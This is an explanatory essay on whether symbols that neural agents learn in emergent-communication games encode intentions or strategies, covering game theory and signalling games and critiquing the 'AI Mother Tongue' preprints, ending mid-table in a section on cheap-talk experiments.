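# Do symbols learned by neural agents encode intentions or strategies?

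## Signals, actions, strategies and intentions: what is being claimed

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents learn through training, without being given meanings for the symbols they use. A neural agent is a program whose behaviour comes from a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, change gradually during training. Researchers place two or more of these agents in a game, let at least one send symbols to another, and reward them for doing well. The symbols are effectively noise at first, but after enough training they often affect how the agents play. Researchers then have to decide how to describe what the symbols do.

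A researcher may report that a symbol carries the sender's intention or strategy, and both are strong claims. Game theorists and philosophers use "intention" and "strategy" for different things, and neither word means the agent's next action. The differences are easier to see in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the small game that game theorists have studied most closely.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells the usual story, in which a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, each gets only a token sentence. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with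 this structure a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story later.

Staying silent is called "cooperating" (with the other prisoner) and confessing is called "defecting". The table gives illustrative payoffs for each outcome, with Row's listed first in each cell. Higher numbers are better.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
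| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single play, only the order of the payoffs matters. Defecting alone is best (5), mutual cooperation comes next (3), then mutual defection (1), and cooperating alone is worst (0).

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row in both cases, so it "strictly dominates" cooperation, and Row can work this out without knowing Column's payoffs. The same reasoning applies to Column. If both players follow it, each gets 1, but each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player could gain by changing only their own move.

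Repetition changes the problem because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. How much it changes depends on whether they know when the game will end. If they know it lasts exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten because there is no later round in which to respond. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies back to round one. Real people mostly do not behave this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in long games of known length, people play much as they do in games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

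If the game instead continues after each round with some probability *p*, the players have no known last round to reason back from. They are practically playing a single round when *p* is close to 0, but future rounds matter a lot when it is close to 1, and cooperating can then be the better choice, depending on what the other player is doing.

### Actions, strategies and intentions

An action is one move, such as cooperating in round four. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the player could face, including those that never come up. Two simple strategies for the repeated game are always-cooperate, which cooperates in every round whatever has happened, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit-for-tat became famous in the early 1980s, when it won two computer tournaments organised by Robert Axelrod.

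Suppose a partner cooperates in every round of a four-round game except the third. A player using always-cooperate cooperates in all four rounds, while a player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first three and defects in the fourth. An observer who saw only the first three rounds could not tell the two players apart, and if the partner never defected, their actions would match for the whole game. Their strategies are still different because they prescribe different actions after a defection.

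Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat also give the partner different incentives. Against always-cooperate, a player who defects in every round earns 5 each time and never faces retaliation. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3), if there is one. If *p* is the chance of another round, the payoffs in the table make that single defection worthwhile only when 2 is greater than 3*p*, or *p* is below two thirds. Defecting forever is worthwhile only when *p* is below one half. When *p* is above two thirds, a self-interested player does best to keep cooperating with tit-for-tat.

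The number of possible strategies grows quickly with the number of rounds. In a two-round game, a strategy specifies an action for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of that round. That is five actions, so there are 2⁵, or 32, strategies. With three rounds, a strategy specifies 21 actions, which allows just over two million strategies. A single symbol from a small alphabet could at best sort these into a few groups.

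An intention is a state of an agent that settles what it will do, guides its action, and persists unless there is reason to revise it. A strategy is only a rule, which can describe a player correctly whether or not the player has such a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this distinction when it discusses "transparent" players, whose intentions others can see. If a player's intention is a move in the game, it is hard to see why anyone should expect the player to carry it out once there is a benefit in ignoring it. The philosopher Peter Danielson avoids this problem by designing players instead of advising them. In his work, a conditional strategy is an algorithm that makes the player what it is and does not involve forming an intention.

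### Cheap talk and Lewis's signalling game

Game theorists call messages that players exchange before they move "cheap talk" if the messages do not directly affect payoffs, are not binding and cannot be verified. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who announces "I will cooperate" has not changed the payoffs and is still free to defect, so talk may achieve nothing.

The philosopher David Lewis described a signalling game in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only that signal and chooses an act. Both want the act to fit the state. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) sets out this game alongside other coordination games. The smallest interesting version has two states, two signals and two acts. In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, Freeborn (2025) makes the two states equally probable and gives both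 players a payoff of 1 when the act fits the state and 0 otherwise.

The sender has four strategies: signal A in state 1 and B in state 2, the reverse, always A, or always B. The receiver also has four, since it can match acts to signals in either of two ways or ignore the signal and always do one of the two acts. Of the sixteen combinations, the players win every round with two, lose every round with two (because they use opposite codes), and win half the time on average with the other twelve. Lewis called the two winning combinations "signalling systems". In a pooling equilibrium, the sender's signal does not depend on the state and the receiver's act does not depend on the signal, so no information passes between them.

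| Pattern | Sender | Receiver | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling system | A in state 1, B in state 2 | act 1 after A, act 2 after B | all |
| Mirror-image system | B in state 1, A in state 2 | act 1 after B, act 2 after A | all |
| Pooling | A in both states | act 1 after either signal | half |

Nothing in the game favours one signalling system over the same system with the signals swapped. Players who could confer beforehand would simply agree on one. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed players who cannot confer and who follow a rule that requires almost no reasoning. The sender has an urn for each of the two states, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, starting with one ball for act 1 and one for act 2. In every round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and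 sends that signal, then the receiver draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act drawn. If they win, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the urn it came from, and if they lose, the urns stay the same.

Suppose that in the first round the state is 2, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws 2, so they win. The sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for signal A holds two balls for act 2 and one for act 1. The next time state 2 comes up, the sender will choose A with probability 2/3, and after an A the receiver will do act 2 with probability 2/3. Counting both signals, their chance of winning in state 2 has risen from 1/2 to 11/18. The next win adds to this small gain.

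Argiento and colleagues prove that these small gains are enough. With probability 1 the share of rounds won approaches 100%, and the players end up with each of the two codes with probability 1/2. The core of the proof is a single quantity. Write *x*₁A for the share of the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1, and so on for the other three kinds, and let

*Q* = *x*₁A · *x*₂B − *x*₁B · *x*₂A.

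When *Q* is zero, the sender's two urns hold A and B in the same proportion, so the signal is independent of the state. When *Q* is positive the sender leans towards one code, and when it is negative towards the other. If *Q* is not zero and neither code is complete, the next round on average moves *Q* further from zero. Useless signalling is therefore unstable, and luck in the early draws decides which code develops.

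A symbol can thus gain a regular use without prior agreement or understanding on either side. In *David Lewis in the Lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015), small groups of people who played Lewis's game also quickly developed conventions about the signals without explicit agreement. They were less likely to do so when there were more than two states or when some states were more common than others.

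Theory predicts failures in the same two cases, when some states are more likely than others and when there are more than two states. The philosopher Brian Skyrms once called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty", but he retracts the claim in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores the signal and always does act 1 already wins 90% of rounds, and a population of such receivers may never start using the signal. With three equally likely states, a pair can get stuck in pooling, using one signal for two of the states and winning two thirds of the time. This happened in 4.7% of the evolutionary simulations that Skyrms cites. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* also finds that urn learning always leads towards a signalling system when there are two states, but can end in pooling when there are more.

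### How a neural agent learns to send a symbol

A neural agent does in a more complicated way what the urns do in a simple one. In place of the urns it has a policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each symbol it could send or each action it could take. One round of training goes like this:

1. The sender's observation enters its network as a list of numbers, and the network computes a score for each symbol in a fixed vocabulary.
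2. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one symbol at random according to them.
3. The symbol enters the receiver's network together with whatever the receiver itself observes. That network produces probabilities for the possible actions, and the program draws one.
4. The game pays out a reward.
5. The training procedure adjusts the weights of both networks so that rewarded choices become likelier in similar circumstances.

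The simplest rule for the fifth step has the name REINFORCE. If π(*m* | *o*) is the probability that the policy gives to symbol *m* after observation *o*, and *r* is the reward, the rule changes the weights by

learning rate × *r* × (the gradient of log π(*m* | *o*)).

The gradient is the direction in which the weights must move to make *m* more probable, and the reward sets how far they move. Suppose a sender has two symbols, its weights are simply the symbols' scores, and both scores are 0, so each symbol has a probability of 50%. It sends the first symbol and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the first score rises to 0.5, the second falls to −0.5, and the first symbol's probability rises to about 73%. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, just as a loss changes nothing with the urns. (Many versions subtract an average reward first, so that a failure makes the symbol less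 likely.) Each urn belongs to one state, but a network uses the same weights for every observation, so what it learns in one situation also changes how it acts in others, and this matters for interpretation.

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained agents in this way on photographs. The sender and receiver saw the same two pictures, which showed things from two different categories out of 463, such as cats, apples and cars. Only the sender knew which picture was the target. It sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, the receiver chose a picture, and both earned 1 if the choice was correct and 0 if not. After 50,000 training games, the pairs succeeded in 99 to 100% of test games. Senders with the simpler of two network designs achieved this using only two symbols, even when 100 were available.

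In the Prisoner's Dilemma the procedure is the same, but each agent's reward is its own payoff from the table, so an outcome that makes one agent's symbol more likely may be bad for the other agent. If an agent sends a message and then moves, its payoff reinforces the message and the move together. No one ever tells the agents that a symbol stands for cooperating.

### Four claims in one sentence

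Imagine that after such training one agent tends to send symbol 7 before it cooperates, and a researcher writes that symbol 7 "encodes an intention or strategy". The sentence could make any of four claims, which run from the weakest to the strongest:

1. **The symbol forecasts the sender's next action.** Someone who knows that the agent has sent symbol 7 can predict its next move better than someone who does not.
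2. **The symbol identifies the sender's strategy.** It separates senders that follow one complete rule, such as tit-for-tat, from senders that follow another, such as always-cooperate, including in what they would do in situations that have not arisen.
3. **The symbol expresses an intention.** The sender is in a state that settles what it will do and guides it in doing it, and it sends symbol 7 because it is in that state.
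4. **The sender means something by the symbol.** It aims to affect the receiver by getting the receiver to recognise that very aim.

The fourth claim is close to what people ordinarily assume about one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* starts from the natural idea that speakers use words to express what they intend to convey to their hearers.

The name a researcher gives a symbol does not establish which claim about it is true. Suppose the researcher calls symbol 7 "cooperate". This name is a label, which an observer usually chooses after noticing what tends to go with the symbol. The symbol's content is what it is about, on some stated theory of meaning. Neither network receives the label, so renaming symbol 7 "defect", or anything else, would not change any probability in either policy.

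A label can also fit the data well and still be wrong. Lazaridou and colleagues compared their agents' symbols with ordinary categories such as mammals and weapons, and found that objects of the same category shared a symbol more often than chance would produce. Where the sender used only two symbols, they described the pattern as a noisy split between living and non-living things. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni later trained agents on the same game and tested them on blobs of random visual noise, an experiment described in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020). The agents communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the photographs. Lazaridou and Baroni conclude that the agents were probably using the symbols to compare shallow visual properties of the two images. If so, a label such as "dog" would have described the photographs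 in the test set rather than what the symbol meant to the agents.

A label can fit a symbol's use perfectly without establishing the symbol's content. In a signalling system, signal A always occurs with both state 1 and act 1, so "the state is 1" and "do act 1" fit it equally well. Symbol 7 has even more possible labels: "I will cooperate", "please cooperate", "you cooperated last time" and "I play tit-for-tat". One record of play can be consistent with all of them, and which of them could be the symbol's content depends partly on the theory of content.

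The word "cooperate" in a results table therefore does not establish any of the four claims. A forecast must hold in rounds the researcher did not use to choose the label. A strategy includes responses to situations that the record may not contain. The last two claims concern the sender's own states, but the researcher chose the label.

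## Check what the symbol is and who gave it its label

For the preprint *AI Mother Tongue* (2025), Liu Hung Ming trained two neural agents on a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they settled on one sequence of symbols that counted as cooperating. Liu concluded that each distinct sequence "likely encapsulates a complex 'intent' or 'strategy' learned by the agent". The preprint gives the experiment's equations, so a reader can work out what a sequence does in the game before deciding what it might mean.

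### How the agents get their symbols

The agents choose their symbols from a codebook, a numbered list of vectors (each vector is a list of numbers). Liu uses a vector-quantised autoencoder to learn the codebook.

An ordinary autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses an input, such as an image, into a short vector, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from that vector. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu added a step between the two. The program searches a list of vectors, called the codebook, for the one nearest to the encoder's vector and passes only that codebook vector to the decoder. The symbol is that vector's number in the list.

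Suppose the codebook has four entries: 0 is (0, 0), 1 is (1, 0), 2 is (0, 1) and 3 is (1, 1). The encoder turns an image into the vector (0.8, 0.3). The squared distances from this vector to the four entries are 0.73, 0.13, 1.13 and 0.53. Entry 1 is the closest, so the symbol is 1, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from (1, 0).

Training reduces the sum of three errors:

reconstruction error + ‖sg[*z*] − *e*‖² + β‖*z* − sg[*e*]‖²

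Here *z* is the encoder's vector, *e* is the nearest codebook entry, and sg ("stop-gradient") marks a quantity that the update treats as fixed. Reducing the reconstruction error makes the decoder's output resemble the input. The middle term moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's vector, in the example from (1, 0) towards (0.8, 0.3). The last term moves the encoder's vector towards the entry, with a weight β that van den Oord and colleagues set to 0.25. According to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), each codebook entry is meant to summarise a cluster of encoder outputs.

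Codes learned in this way can preserve a lot of the input. Van den Oord and colleagues used a codebook of 512 entries to compress photographs to about one forty-third of their original size, and the rebuilt pictures looked only slightly blurrier. When they did the same with recorded speech, the words survived but the intonation changed. But the training always favours codes that help to rebuild the input. Liu's inputs are images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so the codes come to distinguish features of how digits look. None of the three errors involves a partner, a payoff or a choice between cooperating and defecting.

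Both of Liu's agents use the same codebook, which guarantees that symbol 10 enters agent B's network as the same vector that agent A's network uses for it. What B does next depends on B's own policy, so the shared codebook does not by itself support Liu's claim that B can interpret A's sequence and infer the intention behind it. The urn players in Lewis's game also had the same two signals from the start, and they still had to learn what to do after each one.

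A codebook can still be a good source of symbols. Drawing a discrete symbol at random interrupts the gradients from receiver to sender, which makes signalling hard to learn. In *VQEL* (2025), agents first practise alone with a learned codebook, then play with others. They align their symbols more consistently and succeed more often than agents without that practice. This is evidence that codebooks help agents learn to signal, but it doesn't show whether the signals carry intentions.

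### One round of Liu's game

Write *K* for the number of entries in the codebook. According to the equations, a round goes like this:

1. A's policy network receives an encoding of the image and a label for whether the digit is even or odd. It draws a short sequence of codes, such as [10, 15].
2. B's policy network receives A's sequence, together with the image encoding and the label, and draws a sequence of its own.
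3. The program turns each sequence into a move. If the first code in the sequence is below *K*/2, the agent cooperates. Otherwise it defects.
4. The program computes the payoffs. Mutual cooperation pays each agent 4, or 5 in even rounds. Mutual defection pays 0. If only one agent cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −1, or −2 in odd rounds.
5. The program adds the two payoffs and uses the sum, the joint reward, to update both policies with REINFORCE.

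In the first step, A's network selects the codes, which may differ from those the autoencoder would assign to the image. Even the link between code 10 and some visual feature of a digit can therefore disappear once the game begins.

Liu also trains several auxiliary networks alongside the policies. An "intent predictor" takes A's sequence and the even-or-odd label and learns to output whether A cooperates or defects. B has an "intent decoder" that does the same but also takes the image encoding. Other networks learn to predict the joint reward or the other agent's reward from A's sequence. Liu adds terms for these networks' errors to the training loss. Liu presents the networks as a way for the agents to understand the symbols and develop a "theory of mind", which normally means the ability to attribute mental states to others.

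### What the agents did, and how Liu reads it

Liu trained the agents for 10,000 rounds. In roughly the first 100, they sometimes used sequences that counted as defecting, but these soon became rare. Between rounds 100 and 200, they used many different sequences that counted as cooperating. After about round 200, they almost always used the same one, and the joint reward levelled off.

Liu takes the variety in the early rounds as a sign that the agents were doing more than choosing between two moves. For example, a human observer would label both [10, 15] and [20, 33] "cooperate", but Liu suggests that the first could stand for feigning defection in order to cooperate in the end, and the second for waiting to see before deciding to cooperate. The sequence that won out would then be the simplest and most direct cooperative strategy. Liu presents all of this as a possibility, but is firmer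 elsewhere in the preprint, writing that a statistical analysis of codes and moves confirms that the codes carry "behavioral intentions".

### The sequence is the move

The rule in step 3 makes this reading hard to support. The agents take no separate action after sending a sequence, because the sequence itself determines whether they cooperate. A cooperates by sending [10, 15], just as a human participant in a laboratory might cooperate by pressing a button marked C.

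A therefore cannot send a "cooperate" sequence and then defect, so its sequence is not cheap talk. B receives that sequence before choosing its own, so B in effect learns A's move before replying.

Feigned defection would require A to make B expect a defection and then cooperate, but A has already cooperated by the time B receives [10, 15]. B's network might conceivably respond to code 10 as if it belonged to the upper half of the codebook, but Liu reports no test of how B responds to it.

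A cannot wait to see what B does, because A's policy receives the image encoding and the label but not B's sequence or any record of earlier rounds. B could wait and see by copying whatever A did, but one sequence could not show this, because it fixes only one action in one situation. Copying would depend on B's whole policy, including how it responds to sequences that A did not send. If the agents distinguished only even from odd and cooperation from defection, A would have four possible strategies, and B, with four situations to respond to, would have sixteen.

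The same rule explains why an intent predictor could succeed. The predictor receives A's sequence and predicts A's move, which depends only on whether the first code is below *K*/2. A perfect score would show that the predictor had learned which codes are below *K*/2, but it would not be evidence of an earlier state that led A to choose the sequence. The statistical analysis has the same problem, since codes and moves must be associated when the program computes the moves from the codes.

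The experimenter also wrote the labels. The numbers in a codebook are arbitrary. The autoencoder picks the nearest vector whatever its number, so shuffling the numbers would not affect how well it rebuilds images, but it would change which vectors count as cooperating. If Liu had instead written a rule under which the upper half cooperates, the agents would presumably have settled on a sequence from the upper half, and that sequence could have been interpreted in the same way. "Cooperate" is a correct name for the move that [10, 15] produces, but only because of a line in the program, to which the agents contributed nothing.

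In this design, A could send B a real message through its choice among sequences that produce the same move. With a codebook of 64 entries, for example, there are 64 × 64, or 4,096, sequences of two codes, and 2,048 of them count as cooperating. A choice among all 4,096 can carry 12 bits, and the move uses only one. B receives the whole sequence, so A could in principle use the other 11 bits to tell B something. If B replied differently to [10, 15] and [20, 33] when everything else was the same, that would be evidence of such a message. Liu reports no test that separates these two sequences.

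### The joint reward removes the dilemma

The payoffs in step 4 look like a Prisoner's Dilemma, but each agent learns from the sum of both payoffs rather than from its own. The table lists this sum for every outcome.

| Outcome | Odd round: A, B | Odd round: joint reward | Even round: A, B | Even round: joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4, 4 | 8 | 5, 5 | 10 |
| Only A cooperates | −2, 5 | 3 | −1, 5 | 4 |
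| Only B cooperates | 5, −2 | 3 | 5, −1 | 4 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In an odd round, if B cooperates, the joint reward is 8 when A cooperates and 3 when A defects. If B defects, it is 3 when A cooperates and 0 when A defects. In an even round, the corresponding rewards are 10 and 4 if B cooperates, and 4 and 0 if B defects. The same holds for B, so cooperation strictly dominates defection for both agents, the reverse of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

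Only the odd rounds have the usual structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The even rounds would not be a proper one even if each agent learned from its own payoff, because an agent whose partner cooperates gets 5 whether it cooperates or defects, and so gains nothing by defecting.

Liu attributes the agents' convergence on cooperation to Nash equilibrium. With individual payoffs, the only equilibrium of an odd round is mutual defection. The agents reached mutual cooperation because the joint reward makes it the only equilibrium, and they could do so without reading each other's sequences. An agent that ignored the image, the label and its partner and always chose codes from the lower half would play perfectly. Liu accepts much of this, explaining that the even-or-odd context only changed the size of the rewards and that cooperating led directly to the highest total.

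### Why one sequence took over

Liu explains the final pattern as the agents filtering out inefficient codes and keeping the most direct strategy. A simpler explanation also fits. All the sequences that begin with a lower-half code produce the same move and, if the partner's reply does not change, the same reward. An untrained policy chooses more or less at random, so it uses many of them. Training first makes the defecting sequences rarer, because they receive less reward. The reward does not favor any one of the cooperating sequences, but the policy can still settle on one by chance.

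With rewards this large, REINFORCE can settle on one choice quickly. In the earlier example with two symbols, a reward of 8 instead of 1 would raise the chosen symbol's probability from 50% to more than 99.9%. Real learning rates are much smaller and Liu's loss includes a term that encourages variety, so the process takes longer. But a sequence that by chance comes up a few more times than others early on can still become more likely than them, as happened with the urns.

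This account explains both the variety in rounds 100 to 200 and its disappearance without hidden strategies. The preprint's data do not rule out Liu's explanation or favour it, because both accounts predict many cooperating sequences at first and only one later.

A sequence that A sends nearly every time also gives B almost no information, since B could have expected it. If A sent one sequence 99% of the time and a second sequence otherwise, each message would carry about 0.08 bits on average. So after round 200, the agents had mostly stopped using whatever extra room for messages the codebook offered.

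### The claim to need no inductive bias

Liu's main aim was to show that agents with a codebook can learn to communicate without an inductive bias, which is any feature of a learning system that makes it favour some solutions over others. Liu was criticising *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019), which added training incentives for positive signalling and positive listening because agents without centralised training often fail to discover a use for messages. A sender gains little from signalling clearly while nobody listens, and a receiver gains little from listening while the signals are noise.

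Liu leaves out the two incentives that Eccles and colleagues proposed, but the agents still have other inductive biases. They share a codebook and a reward, a fixed rule assigns the value "cooperate" to half of the codes, and the auxiliary losses train networks to connect sequences with moves and rewards. A's value network also receives B's sequence, which is a form of centralised training.

Liu also compared the two approaches on this task. With the added incentives, the agents failed to reach a stable high reward in more than 10,000 rounds, and the joint reward sometimes fell to zero. With neither the incentives nor the full codebook method, they reached a stable high reward after about 9,000 rounds. Liu interprets the failure as a breakdown in communication. But a joint reward of zero means that both agents defected, which they could have avoided without communicating.

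The incentives may have caused some of the trouble. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) describes the bias for positive listening as encouraging a receiver to act differently after different messages. This is useful when different messages require different actions. But in Liu's game the best reply to every sequence is to cooperate, so an incentive to vary the reply would push B towards defecting some of the time. Whether this happened depends on how Liu implemented the comparison, but this explanation is at least as plausible as the idea that the agents lacked an inner language.

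Some details of the experiment are also hard to pin down, because the preprint describes them in more than one way:

- The text makes the rewards depend on whether the digit in the image is even or odd, while the formula uses the number of the round. If the formula is right, the image has no bearing on the payoffs.
- The equations give B the image encoding and the label. A later description mentions only A's sequence. B has something to learn from A about the image only in the later description.
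- The text gives the joint reward for mutual cooperation as 3 + 3 = 6, but the formula gives 8 or 10. If 6 were correct and the other payoffs stayed the same, cooperation would still dominate.
- One of the auxiliary losses measures errors in predicting the other agent's reward in one passage and errors in predicting its sequence in another.

None of these differences supports the claim about intentions, but they make it harder for anyone repeating the experiment to be sure they have run the same one.

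Liu's experiment supports the more modest conclusion that a convention can form without anyone choosing it in advance. Within about 200 rounds, two networks that learned from a joint reward found the half of the codebook that earned the most reward. They then kept to a single sequence, though many others would have worked equally well. This suggests that agents can use a learned codebook as their set of outputs. Of the four claims a researcher might make about a symbol, the experiment supports only the weakest, which is that the symbol predicts the sender's next action. That claim is trivially true here because the symbol and the action are the same event.

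### The follow-up has no agents in it

*Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue* (Liu, 2025), a second preprint from August 2025, applies a codebook to sorting news texts into four categories: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. A single two-layer network does the sorting. Each layer assigns the text one of 256 symbols, and a "gate" score between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the symbol gets. The network has no partner and plays no game, and the two sequences from the first preprint do not appear. Liu cites the earlier conclusions about spontaneous communication as established results but does not test them.

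The classifier performed poorly. It put 50.94% of texts in the right category after the first phase of training and 47.32% after the second, compared with about 25% for guessing. The preprint nevertheless describes its accuracy as competitive. It also reports that training made the symbols purer, meaning more closely tied to one category, but has placeholders in square brackets where the average scores should be. It attaches p-values to these missing scores, although it says earlier that the study did no formal hypothesis testing. Two of the works it discusses are also placeholders.

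One worked example shows how easily people can read a meaning into a symbol. For a headline about attacks in the Iraq war, the analysis program retrieved a similar stored text and found that both layers had assigned it symbol 227. The predicted category was World. But of the 598 times symbol 227 had appeared, 209 were with Sports texts, 179 with Business and 143 with Science and Technology, which leaves only 67, or about 11%, for World.

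Liu explains the mismatch by saying that the network relied on the whole pattern, 227 followed by 227, which had its own accuracy rate. But that pattern made up 596 of the symbol's 598 appearances, so it hardly differs from the single symbol, and it led to a correct answer 49.33% of the time. Liu still calls the result a convincing "reasoning story".

The same preprint also traces a headline about a basketball championship. The symbols are again 227 and 227, with gate scores of 0.41 and 0.89, nearly the same as the Iraq headline's 0.405 and 0.885. The basketball headline came out as Sports and the Iraq headline as World, so something other than the symbols and their scores must have made the difference. The follow-up therefore adds no evidence that the sequences in the first experiment carried intentions or strategies, and if anything it is a reason to be more cautious about reading meanings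 into the codes.

### Questions to ask about any set-up

A reader can answer most of the following questions from the methods section of a study or from its code, without running anything.

1. Does the program turn the symbol into the action, or does the agent choose an action separately? If the agent cannot send the symbol and then act otherwise, a perfect match between the two is guaranteed.
2. Who connected the symbol with its label, and when? A rule that the experimenter wrote before training makes the label part of the game. A label that a researcher chose afterwards is only a hypothesis.
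3. What did the symbols represent before the agents used them? If another network learned them, its training objective shows what they had to be good for.
4. Which number does the training procedure reward? The payoff table may describe one game while the agents learn from a sum, an average or a bonus that turns it into another. The dominance comparisons need to use the numbers that reach the update.
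5. What information does each policy receive? An agent can only react to a partner's last move, or wait for a signal, if that move or signal is among its inputs or stored in its memory.
6. Does any auxiliary loss train the relationship that the study reports as a finding? A network that learns to predict cooperation from a symbol will usually find whatever regularity the experimenter put there.
7. How often does each symbol occur at the end of training, and has anyone compared two symbols that share a label while holding the rest of the situation fixed? Without that comparison, a different meaning for each one is a guess.

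## Check whether the game gives an intention signal anything to do

If agents choose their actions separately from their symbols, and nobody assigned the symbols meanings in advance, a symbol could signal to a partner what the sender is about to do. Whether symbols acquire this use in training depends largely on the payoffs, so a reader can often predict the outcome before looking at the results.

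### Three conditions

A signal of intention can be informative and stay in use only if all of the following hold:

1. **The sender's action varies.** If an agent always cooperates, its partner can expect cooperation without a message. A message about an even choice between two actions can carry up to one bit, but a message about an action that never changes carries none.
2. **The receiver's best reply depends on the sender's action.** Otherwise the receiver does just as well by ignoring the message.
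3. **The sender gains when the receiver reads it correctly.** Suppose symbol 7 makes the partner more likely to cooperate, and the sender profits from this whatever it does itself. Training will then make symbol 7 more common before both actions, until it no longer separates them.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting is always the receiver's best reply, so predicting the sender's move doesn't help it. The sender always does better if the receiver cooperates, earning 3 instead of 0 when it cooperates itself and 5 instead of 1 when it defects. A sender that is about to defect therefore gains by passing for a cooperator. If training works as it should, both agents also end up defecting every time, so the sender's intention never varies and a signal of it would carry no information.

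A shared reward removes the conflict but can make the signal just as useless. With Liu's joint reward, both agents soon cooperated nearly every time, so a message about the next move added almost no information.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a game that meets all three conditions. Susan and Roberto want to eat together at one of three equally good restaurants. Each gets 3 if they go to the same one and 0 if they go to different ones. If Susan picks one at random and says nothing, Roberto finds her a third of the time and earns 1 on average. If she tells him where she is going, he earns 3. Susan gains just as much, and she would lose by misleading him.

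Even in this game, a signal may not stay useful. Two neural agents that play it thousands of times could learn to always go to restaurant 2, so Susan's action would stop varying. An experimenter can prevent this by giving the sender private information that changes from round to round, such as which restaurant is open.

Even when all three conditions hold, a signal may not develop. Farrell and Rabin note that cheap talk always allows a "babbling" equilibrium, the counterpart of pooling in Lewis's game. They find this implausible for people who share a language, since Roberto already knows what "I'm off to Eatery 2" means. Babbling is a real possibility for neural agents that start without a language.

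### Aumann's argument about promises

Farrell and Rabin use two tests for whether a receiver should believe a message about what the sender will do. A message is "self-signalling" if the sender wants to send it if and only if it is true. It is "self-committing" if a sender that expects to be believed has an incentive to do what it said. Susan's message passes both tests, but "I will cooperate" fails both in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

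In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise can be self-committing and still tell the receiver nothing. His example was a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone. Farrell and Rabin give it these payoffs, with Artemis's first:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
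| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Hunting stag together and hunting rabbits together are both equilibria. If Artemis promises to hunt stag and expects Calliope to believe her, she does best to keep the promise, because she gets 9 instead of 8. But if she plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the same promise either way, so it tells Calliope nothing about her plan.

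Calliope also has to be very confident that Artemis will hunt stag before choosing to do the same. If *q* is the chance that Artemis hunts stag, Calliope earns 9*q* on average from hunting stag and 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*) from hunting rabbits, so stag is the better choice only when *q* is above 7/8.

The difference between these games is easiest to see by comparing the receiver's best reply with the reply the sender would like:

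| Game | Sender's action | Receiver's best reply | Reply the sender wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Restaurants | go to 1 | go to 1 | go to 1 |
| | go to 2 | go to 2 | go to 2 |
| Stag hunt | stag | stag | stag |
| | rabbits | rabbits | stag |

Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument strong but suspect that talk would still help the hunters. Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters whether Artemis speaks before or after she decides what to hunt. Aumann's argument is compelling if she has already decided. If she speaks first, she may keep her promise because she expects Calliope to act on it.

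### What happens when people talk

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In each pair, one student marked a slip of paper to show their intended move, and the other read it before choosing. In some sessions the sender had to choose a move before marking the slip. Charness also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma for comparison. The table counts rounds and treats hunting stag as cooperating.

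| Game | Sender signalled cooperation | Sender then cooperated | Sender cooperated after the other signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, signal first | 315 of 330 | 296 of 315 (94%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
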